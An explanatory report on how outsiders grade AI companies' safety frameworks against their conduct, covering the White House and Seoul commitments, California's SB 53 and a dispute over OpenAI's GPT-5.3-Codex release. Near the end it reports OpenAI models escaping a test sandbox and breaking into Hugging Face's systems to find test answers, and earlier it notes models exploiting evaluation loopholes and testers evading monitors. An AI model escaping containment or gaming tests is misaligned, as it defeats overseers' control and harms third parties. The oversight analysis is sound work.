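# Scoring whether AI companies' published safety policies match their practice

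## What companies promise and what a rating can measure

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on the severe risks those models might pose, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. These policies are generally called safety frameworks, though each company has its own name for them ("responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework", "frontier safety framework"). A safety framework sets out how the company will identify such risks, test its models for them, and respond if the tests find them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California and the European Union have since made parts of this practice law.

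AI companies write and carry out their own safety policies, so outside researchers and watchdog groups have started to grade them. Some grade the documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria. Others grade whole companies, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, does in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Either kind of grade can depend on how a company words its policy, what it publishes about its models, what its staff do, or whether any of this makes a disaster less likely. Anthropic received the Index's highest overall grade in July 2026, a C+, but readers can't tell from the letter alone which of these it was based on.

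### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023 and has compared them since. Its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes excerpts from Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which show how the parts fit together.

OpenAI tracks three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area it sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model is dangerous enough to need new precautions. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what 2021 tools could offer. It can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a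 High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's account of how each kind of harm might happen. OpenAI's leadership can override the group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants removed.

In principle, an outsider could check whether a given model meets the definition of "High." Checking "sufficiently" is harder because OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

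Other frameworks are broadly similar but have gaps. METR compared twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had some provision for accountability. Wording matters as much as coverage. xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage risk, so xAI would not break a promise if it didn't use them.

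A system card, or model card, is a report that a company publishes with a particular model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It comes after the framework, which the company writes in advance for all its most capable models. Comparing the two is the most direct check an outsider can make, although the same company wrote both.

### Where the commitments come from

In this field, a commitment is a company's public statement that it will do something, made either in its own framework or to a government. The White House obtained the first widely cited set in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments. These included having internal and external experts test models before release, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their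 models can and cannot do. None of the eight required the companies to publish a safety framework.

That obligation came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Finally, they agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks, so a company could meet that commitment by explaining that no outsider does.

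Anthropic had published the first framework in September 2023, before Seoul. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025 and still twelve in November 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, so these are twelve of twenty signatories. METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows no framework for six of the others, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Of the remaining two, IBM had summarized its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Whether a company published the document it promised is about the simplest thing a rating could check, and eight of the twenty signatories fail or pass only on a generous reading.

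California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million, as the law firm Orrick noted in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A company can therefore break the law by breaking its own policy, and a watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of doing so. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

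People disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design and disclose their own practices and government bodies get the power to verify their claims. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California has since moved some way towards ARI's view. In November 2026 the Governor put forward recommendations, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification. These are still proposals, and for now a company subject to SB 53 writes most of the standard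 it must meet.

The EU's approach is less direct. The research center CSET explains that the EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as the default way for providers to show they comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must adopt a framework with measurable risk tiers and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which a talk on *The EU Code of Practice* likens to a system card. The talk also lists four risks every signatory must manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

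Companies are still making voluntary pledges. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed ten principles for responsible development, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. So one company may be under several overlapping sets of commitments, including some it wrote itself and some a court could enforce.

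### Promise, disclosure, conduct, effectiveness

A rater may be measuring any of four things: a company's promises, its disclosure (what it tells the public about what it did), its conduct (what it did), or the effectiveness of that conduct (whether it reduces the risk). Raters can easily switch from one to another without noticing.

Suppose that Larch AI publishes a framework promising that, before every release, independent biologists will test the model for at least four weeks, and that Larch will publish their findings and hold the model back until its safeguards withstand their attacks. The promise is excellent because it sets a minimum testing period, states a consequence, and avoids qualifiers such as "may" or "as appropriate". Larch then releases a model whose system card has one sentence on biology, which says that outside experts tested the model and Larch judged its safeguards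 adequate. Disclosure is poor, since the card gives no names, dates or findings. Only Larch and the biologists know that Larch broke its promise by giving them six days with an earlier version of the model.

In another version of the story, the biologists get their four weeks with the right model and find nothing, and Larch publishes their full report. There is no fault in Larch's promise, disclosure or conduct. Yet a month after release, a user finds a phrasing that gets past the safeguards, even though Larch did everything it promised.

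Someone who grades Larch's framework will give it high marks in both stories. Someone who grades the system card will see a difference but will have to guess at the reason, because the thin card in the first story fits a company that skipped the work as well as it fits one that did the work and didn't report it. Real data has the same ambiguity. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and for only nine were the results available at or before launch. This is very poor disclosure, but it is almost no evidence of how much the companies test, since they could have run any number of tests privately.

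The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release. A company could therefore run every test it promised, report the results honestly, and still be wrong about what its model can do.

Existing ratings try to score promises, practice and outcomes separately. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks in one domain, "implemented assessments, not stated commitments" in another, and "demonstrated safety outcomes" in a third. The separation is imperfect because most of the evidence that a company implemented an assessment is the company's own account of it. The Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.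 It then averages all its domains into a single grade.

### The steps of a rating

Ratings of all kinds follow roughly the same steps. The raters choose a standard, gather evidence, score it, combine the scores, publish the result and hear the companies' responses. The choices they make at each step can raise or lower a company's rating even if the company changes nothing.

A rater can judge a company against its own words, a pledge or law that binds several companies, or an outside ideal. Stelling and colleagues used an outside ideal, drawing their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This lets raters compare companies on equal terms, but a company may be marked down for not doing something it never promised. Judging companies by their own words avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because a company that promises little has few commitments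 it can break. Companies also revise their policies. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onward, so a rater has to establish which version was in force at the relevant time. The rater may also have to choose between documents, since Anthropic published a separate framework for compliance with SB 53 alongside its main policy.

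Raters then break the standard into indicators, which are questions they score separately, such as whether outside experts tested the model before release. Each indicator requires evidence, but for much of what matters, no public evidence exists. In those cases raters use a proxy, something outsiders can observe that stands in for a practice they cannot. For example, companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their model weights, so the Future of Life Institute looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. But a company might carefully study whether its model can break into other people's computers and still protect its own computers poorly.

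Raters score evidence using a rubric, a set of written rules for what evidence earns what score. A rubric for outside testing might give no points if there is no sign of a test, one if the company states that a test took place, two if it names the testers and the dates, and three if the testers publish their own report. Larch's one-sentence card earns one point under this rubric. Under a looser rubric that counts any statement of outside testing as a pass, the same sentence earns full marks.

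Larch can also receive two kinds of score on the same subject. A text score rates the wording of a safety framework, taken at face value, while a conduct score rates the evidence that the company did what it promised. Suppose Larch gets 90 out of 100 for text and 30 for conduct. Its plain average is 60, the same as that of a company that promised moderately, kept to most of it, and scored 60 on both. If the raters give text three quarters of the weight, Larch rises to 75. If they give conduct three quarters, it drops to 45. The other company stays at 60 either way. The evidence does not show which weighting is right, and the Institute sets none within its domains, so each of its reviewers decides how much each indicator counts.

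After a rating is published, a company can correct a mistake, supply new evidence, rewrite its policy or ignore the rating. The Institute invites some of this input earlier by sending companies a survey before it grades them, and five of the nine companies in its July 2026 edition answered. The answers fill gaps in the public record, but the companies giving them also have the most to gain from a better grade.

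## Scoring public conduct against a list of promises

The White House commitments of 2023 are useful for grading conduct because sixteen companies eventually made the same eight promises. Seven companies signed first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. But the White House never specified what would count as keeping most of the promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and assessed every company on each one, which gave 480 scores.

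### From a pledge to a yes-or-no question

In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", as well as to advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Nobody could score that wording as met or unmet. Wang and colleagues split it into four indicators, one for each promise, and kept the White House's words. They then wrote a criterion for each indicator. To pass on trust and safety, a company had to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had the resources or authority to deal with risks.

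Google passed because its trust and safety team reviews products before they launch. Inflection passed because its safety team has the authority to block malicious users. OpenAI failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team, although the company had set up a Safety and Security Committee.

This result depends heavily on the criterion. Companies had promised to empower these teams, not to call them by a particular name, and another group of researchers might have accepted OpenAI's committee. Wang and colleagues also refined some of their criteria while scoring, as they found out where they disagreed. Two of them scored all 480 pairs independently, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

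They also accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had released by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards and usage policies. This excluded journalism, leaks and outside analysis. After collecting the main documents by hand, they ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done on each indicator since the start of 2023, and they reviewed the pages it linked to. A company got the point for an indicator if they found enough public evidence, and zero otherwise.

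Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged each company by its flagship, which meant o1 for OpenAI, Llama 3.3 for Meta and Phi-4 for Microsoft. This was practical, but it does not quite match what the companies signed. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. On a literal reading, a company that signed in July and never built such a model had not yet promised anything about its models.

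Wang and colleagues argue that using only company documents is fairer, because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. The conduct score therefore rests entirely on self-reported evidence.

### The results

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%, then Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 53.3%.

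The averages for the eight commitments are further apart:

| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information on risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
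| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Every indicator counts equally in a company's total, so public reporting counts more than twice as much as protecting model weights. When Wang and colleagues count the eight commitments equally instead, the overall average drops to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google.

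The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Some of this gap comes from the scoring itself, because Forum membership alone earned a company two points on information sharing, worth 6.7 percentage points. The July 2023 signatories also averaged more than the September group, 69.0% to 44.6%, but this is largely the same gap, because six of the seven July signatories are the Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average.

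Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of all, which Wang and colleagues report as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference is due to how Palantir, a software company, is scored on the three indicators. If Palantir gets zero on all three, eleven companies have no points, the other five share 8 of the 48 possible points, and the average is 17%. In the final tables, Palantir gets all three points by default because Wang and colleagues did not consider it a developer of frontier models. That leaves ten companies at zero and raises the total to 11 points, or 22.9%. Their discussion of the results still has eleven companies at zero and none with full marks, which fits only the lower figure. The same three points raise Palantir's overall score from 36.7% to 46.7%, above Cohere's, although the researchers had learned nothing about Palantir's security practices.

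The ten remaining zeros cover different situations. IBM and Nvidia sell relevant security services to customers but had not made clear that they use them on their own models. Meta had announced that it intended to watch for insider threats but had not shown that it did. Meta and Stability AI also let anyone download the weights of the models on which the study judged them. The pledge covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it could apply to those models only before their release.

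### What earns a point

Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, so readers can check each decision. Some of these decisions matter more than the differences between companies.

The 92% average for marking AI-generated content is the clearest case. Eight of the sixteen companies had flagship products that produced no audio or images, so Wang and colleagues gave them full points on this measure. Those 32 points were one in eight of all the points in the study. Adobe and Inflection both finished with 11 points out of 30. Adobe earned four of its points by building tools that attach a record of origin to images, audio and video, and by founding a coalition to promote such records. Inflection received four points because its chatbot only writes text. If the researchers had left out indicators that did not apply, Adobe would have stayed at 36.7% and Inflection would have dropped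 to 26.9%.

There is a case for scoring it their way, because Inflection did not break its promise and a zero would have suggested that it had. But a promise that a company cannot break is no evidence of how it treats promises it could break, and averaging the two kinds together will inflate the scores of companies with narrow product lines.

Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships against child sexual abuse material with Thorn, a nonprofit, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that Meta also encrypts messages on its platforms end to end, which prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. They still gave Meta the point because they credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They used this rule so that they could treat all sixteen companies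 alike.

It is hard to see how Wang and colleagues could have applied a stricter rule. To count encryption against a company, they would have had to decide whether its benefits for privacy outweigh its harm to children, and "advance privacy" is another of the 30 indicators. The lenient rule does mean that a "yes" shows only that a company did something for children, not that children are safer on balance. The researchers themselves doubt whether commitments this vague mean very much.

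A company scores zero when no relevant evidence is found, just as it does when the evidence falls short, and missing evidence is the reason for a large share of the failures. Yet only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven in full, publish nothing about them, and still fail. It might even have good reason to publish nothing, since a detailed account of how a company watches its own staff for theft would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more.

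Partial disclosure doesn't always earn credit. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one event, the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, though the companies had promised a testing regime for all major releases. Cohere's flagship in the study, Command R+, came out in 2024, so it can't have been tested at that event.

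The indicator on limitations is similarly uneven. Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI failed because its system card for o1, though it details several safety challenges, did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively.

In one place, the yes-or-no questions require more than the promise did. Companies pledged to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator worth one point. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta had added AI to their existing programs, while Inflection, which had none, started a new one. All five had done what they pledged but scored 50%. If either option had been enough for full marks, eight companies would have scored 100% and the average would have been 50% instead of 34.4%.

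The broad ranking is still useful. Apple scored four points and OpenAI 25, and no plausible change to these rules would close that gap. But many of the companies in the middle are separated by ten percentage points or less, which is about as much as a single rule can shift a score.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 avoid part of the problem with silence, because the companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A company that had not published one by February 10, 2025, when the summit in France opened, had broken its promise, whatever it was doing internally.

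The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, and gave the companies letter grades. Ten had not fulfilled every component, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, later cited the tracker and divided the ten into four companies that complied partially and six that fell short.

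Meta had published a framework shortly before the deadline, but publishing one did not guarantee a good grade, and neither did fulfilling every component. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, although it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

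Here the tracker starts to depend on judgment. Meta, for instance, promised in its framework to provide security against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google described the protections in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies did the same. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, but make no exception for measures that cost too much or that rivals have not adopted. A rater could reasonably conclude that Google had published the framework it promised, or that a framework the company reserves the right not to follow does not fulfil the promise.

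The tracker's author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously. The grades were one person's opinionated view of what the companies had committed to and, where there was evidence, how they had followed through. They therefore mix text and conduct, and are much less reliable than the finding that a company has or hasn't published a framework.

The author also planned to update the tracker as companies released or revised their policies. The basic count has hardly changed, though. Ten of the original sixteen signatories are among the twelve companies METR counted in December 2025, and ten had complied fully or partially in February, according to ITU.

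### When is a promise kept?

The two scorecards treat an incomplete effort differently. Wang and colleagues give partial credit, so a company that does two thirds of what it promised gets two thirds of the marks. The Midas Project, in its main finding, counts a company among the ten that fell short if even one component is missing.

The choice of rule can change which company ranks first. Under the stricter rule, which counts only the White House commitments on which a company met every indicator, Anthropic has five out of eight (red-teaming, information sharing, rewards for reporting flaws, public reporting, and marking AI content) and OpenAI has four. Anthropic's credit for marking AI content was awarded by default, but it still leads four to three if that commitment is excluded. OpenAI leads under partial credit because it scored points on more of the commitments, including two points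 for helping with society's greatest challenges, where Anthropic got none.

Neither rule is obviously right. All-or-nothing scoring suits a promise whose parts depend on each other. For example, restricting access to model weights does little good if the weights are stored on an insecure server. It suits the eighth White House commitment badly, because a company that funds AI training for workers has done some good even if it doesn't explain the technology to citizens.

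Companies' own views on whether they kept their promises don't always match the scores. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting and required information sharing to go beyond what is already public. The White House had not defined information sharing, so each side supplied its own definition. Salesforce took credit for its bug bounty program but got no point because it had not specified that the program covers its AI systems.

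### Writing promises that can be checked

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments settle such definitions when they negotiate the commitments. Each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show a company has met it. To take an invented example, a company could replace the pledge to empower trust and safety teams with a promise to name a team that can delay a release, and to publish each year the team's size and the number of releases it delayed. A grader could score that promise in minutes. Outsiders could also see if the company broke it, which may be one reason voluntary commitments are seldom this specific.

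They also want commitments to fit the companies that make them. The White House asked much the same of all sixteen companies, including some that largely don't build models, which is why Palantir and Inflection received default points. A government could tailor the promises to each company or each stage of the supply chain, so that companies that train models promise to protect weights and companies that run platforms make promises about content. The White House moved in this direction with its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties for their different platforms.

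Finally, Wang and colleagues think companies should have to show the public what they did, for example in a report six months after signing that goes through the commitments one by one. They point to a page where Anthropic lists its commitments and matches them to its actions. They add that the page shows only Anthropic's own view of that match and does not prove that the company met their standard or the White House's.

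The scores don't measure whether signing changed what the companies did, because a company gets the same point for a new program as for one it already had. For example, two of Meta's points are for a university partnership on climate change and a free course on deep learning, and the sources for both date from 2022, the year before Meta made the promise.

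## Checking one model release against the framework's own words

Many rules in a safety framework take the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". An outsider can test such a rule on a single release without assigning points or weights. The tester finds out whether the rule's trigger has occurred, then looks in the public record for the action the company promised. If the trigger has occurred without the promised action, the company has broken its own policy and, if SB 53 covers the company, possibly the law.

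In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether OpenAI broke a rule.

### The rule and its trigger

The rule comes from a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each level of danger, the table lists the ability that defines the level, the harm it could cause, and the safeguards OpenAI will require. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's required safeguards then include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means large-scale use by its own staff. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, perhaps by deceiving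 them or sabotaging their work.

The trigger is easy to establish because OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the release as the first the company is treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three hacking tests and completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor. Even though the rating was precautionary, OpenAI wrote that it activated "the associated safeguards".

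There are four of these, and the system card has something on each:

| What OpenAI requires at High | What the system card shows | Can an outsider tell if OpenAI did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls that meet its High standard | A short, general description of layered defenses | No |
| Safeguards against misuse before outside release | Refusal training, monitoring, account bans and identity checks | Yes, but not whether they are good enough |
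| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that reviews what the model did after the fact | Yes, and by OpenAI's account they fell short of its standard |
| Contributions to better cyberdefense | A free security tool for some open-source projects and an access program for defenders | Yes, though almost any contribution would count |

The passage on security is very general and refers to protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", an earlier product. The passage on misuse is much more detailed and includes results unfavorable to OpenAI. Hired testers found six techniques that got past its main monitor on every request they tried, and the UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI is entitled to make that judgment itself, so an outsider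 can't show that it broke the rule.

The Midas Project's complaint is about the third row. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it didn't stop the model while it was acting. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which its framework requires it to explain how its safeguards reduce a risk. OpenAI therefore supplied the evidence that the action was missing, but argued that the rule didn't apply.

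### Was the rule ambiguous?

OpenAI made this defense in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needs these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant that the safeguards are needed when the High rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

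The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the cybersecurity row of OpenAI's table, but in the column on harms, which describes two. The first is that malicious people will carry out more attacks, which the safeguards against misuse are meant to prevent. The second is that a model will get around OpenAI's own sandboxing and monitoring, which the safeguards against misalignment are meant to prevent. The phrase about autonomy belongs to the second harm. If a model lacks the autonomy to cause that harm, the safeguards against misalignment have nothing to prevent. This is the best argument for OpenAI, and it is plausible as an account of the rule's purpose.

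The reading that excuses OpenAI from writing a Safeguards Report when a model lacks autonomy fits the framework's wording less well. The safeguards column has a condition about scale but none about autonomy. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make about a misaligned model in a Safeguards Report, so OpenAI seems to need a report even if it argues that the model lacks autonomy. Another table calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report when a model is High in any area, but it lists this as a "potential response" in a row about long-range autonomy, so either side can cite it.

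Most outside readers who commented took the Midas Project's side. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same view in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex is also good at coding* (2026). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's post from April 2025, ten months before the release, had also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

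The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, even if OpenAI is describing its intentions honestly. OpenAI did not make those intentions public until the day of the release. The Midas Project argues that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model, which seems right under either reading. If a company can explain what a rule meant after it has been triggered, an outsider can never show that the company broke it.

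### Ruling out autonomy

On OpenAI's own reading, it still had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it lacks "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and has had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the proxies, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

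The proxies only weakly support that conclusion. The model scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor, according to figures Mowshowitz collected. The system card doesn't specify what score would have counted as autonomous. Other passages in the card point towards autonomy. OpenAI describes the simulated attacks as suggesting "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it to test planning and recovery from errors.

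Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently, a point that doesn't depend on how one reads the rule. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. It could not rule out long-range autonomy either, but there it took the lack of evidence as a reason to assume the ability was absent. This may not break any rule, since the framework leaves such decisions to "holistic judgment". But OpenAI used a more lenient standard of proof for the condition that would have made the rating burdensome than for the rating itself.

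Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the point. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, but OpenAI has never set a threshold, so a high rank doesn't show that a model crosses one.

### After the release

The same rule came up again within a month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published on March 5, 2026, reports that the company applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time.

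In July 2026, OpenAI reported a break-in by its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and a second model that the company had not released had escaped from a locked-down test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*), which would seem to meet any reasonable definition of long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. His question is harder to answer than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI's condition appears to have been met. These were later models, so the incident is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

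A stricter rule may also have applied. OpenAI promises that if a model is Critical in cybersecurity, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought the models had reached that level on a plain reading. But he pointed out that one route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack would qualify. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models were Critical, the company didn't answer but said it was conducting a review.

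In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Under its new monitoring, a flagged process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). This is much closer to the safeguard that was missing in February. OpenAI had promised that month to make the meaning of the disputed wording more explicit in future versions of the framework, and in August it was still preparing the next version.

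### What California has done

OpenAI responded to the Midas Project's accusation by saying it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta was then building an AI accountability program, he told Reuters in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI investigation in that headline concerned sexualized images, not safety frameworks.

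The California Attorney General's Office acted publicly against OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack. It announced a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in mid-November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the charges as making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance. Of the two, only the deception claim might depend on whether OpenAI followed its own framework, because a company that publishes a rule and ignores it has arguably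 misled people. These steps have centered on cybersecurity incidents, and California has announced no penalty over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

A case about that release would also depend on which document SB 53 makes binding. The Midas Project relied on the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI also has a separate, undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under the California law. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" but sets no rule linking a cybersecurity rating to safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI also writes there that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", which a prosecutor could cite to argue that both are binding. If only the newer document counts, OpenAI could break the disputed rule without breaking SB 53's duty to follow its framework. It could still be liable for misleading statements about compliance,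 which the law bans separately.

The penalties are small, and Mowshowitz doubts that a company would delay a release by even a day to avoid fines of a few million. The law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* gives three examples of likely violations: failing to publish or update a framework, to make required disclosures, or to report serious incidents. A regulator can establish these failures to produce a document far more easily than a failure to protect against misalignment. OpenAI had lobbied against the original bill, but in August it asked California to go further and require monitoring of models during development, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

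### Missing and late system cards

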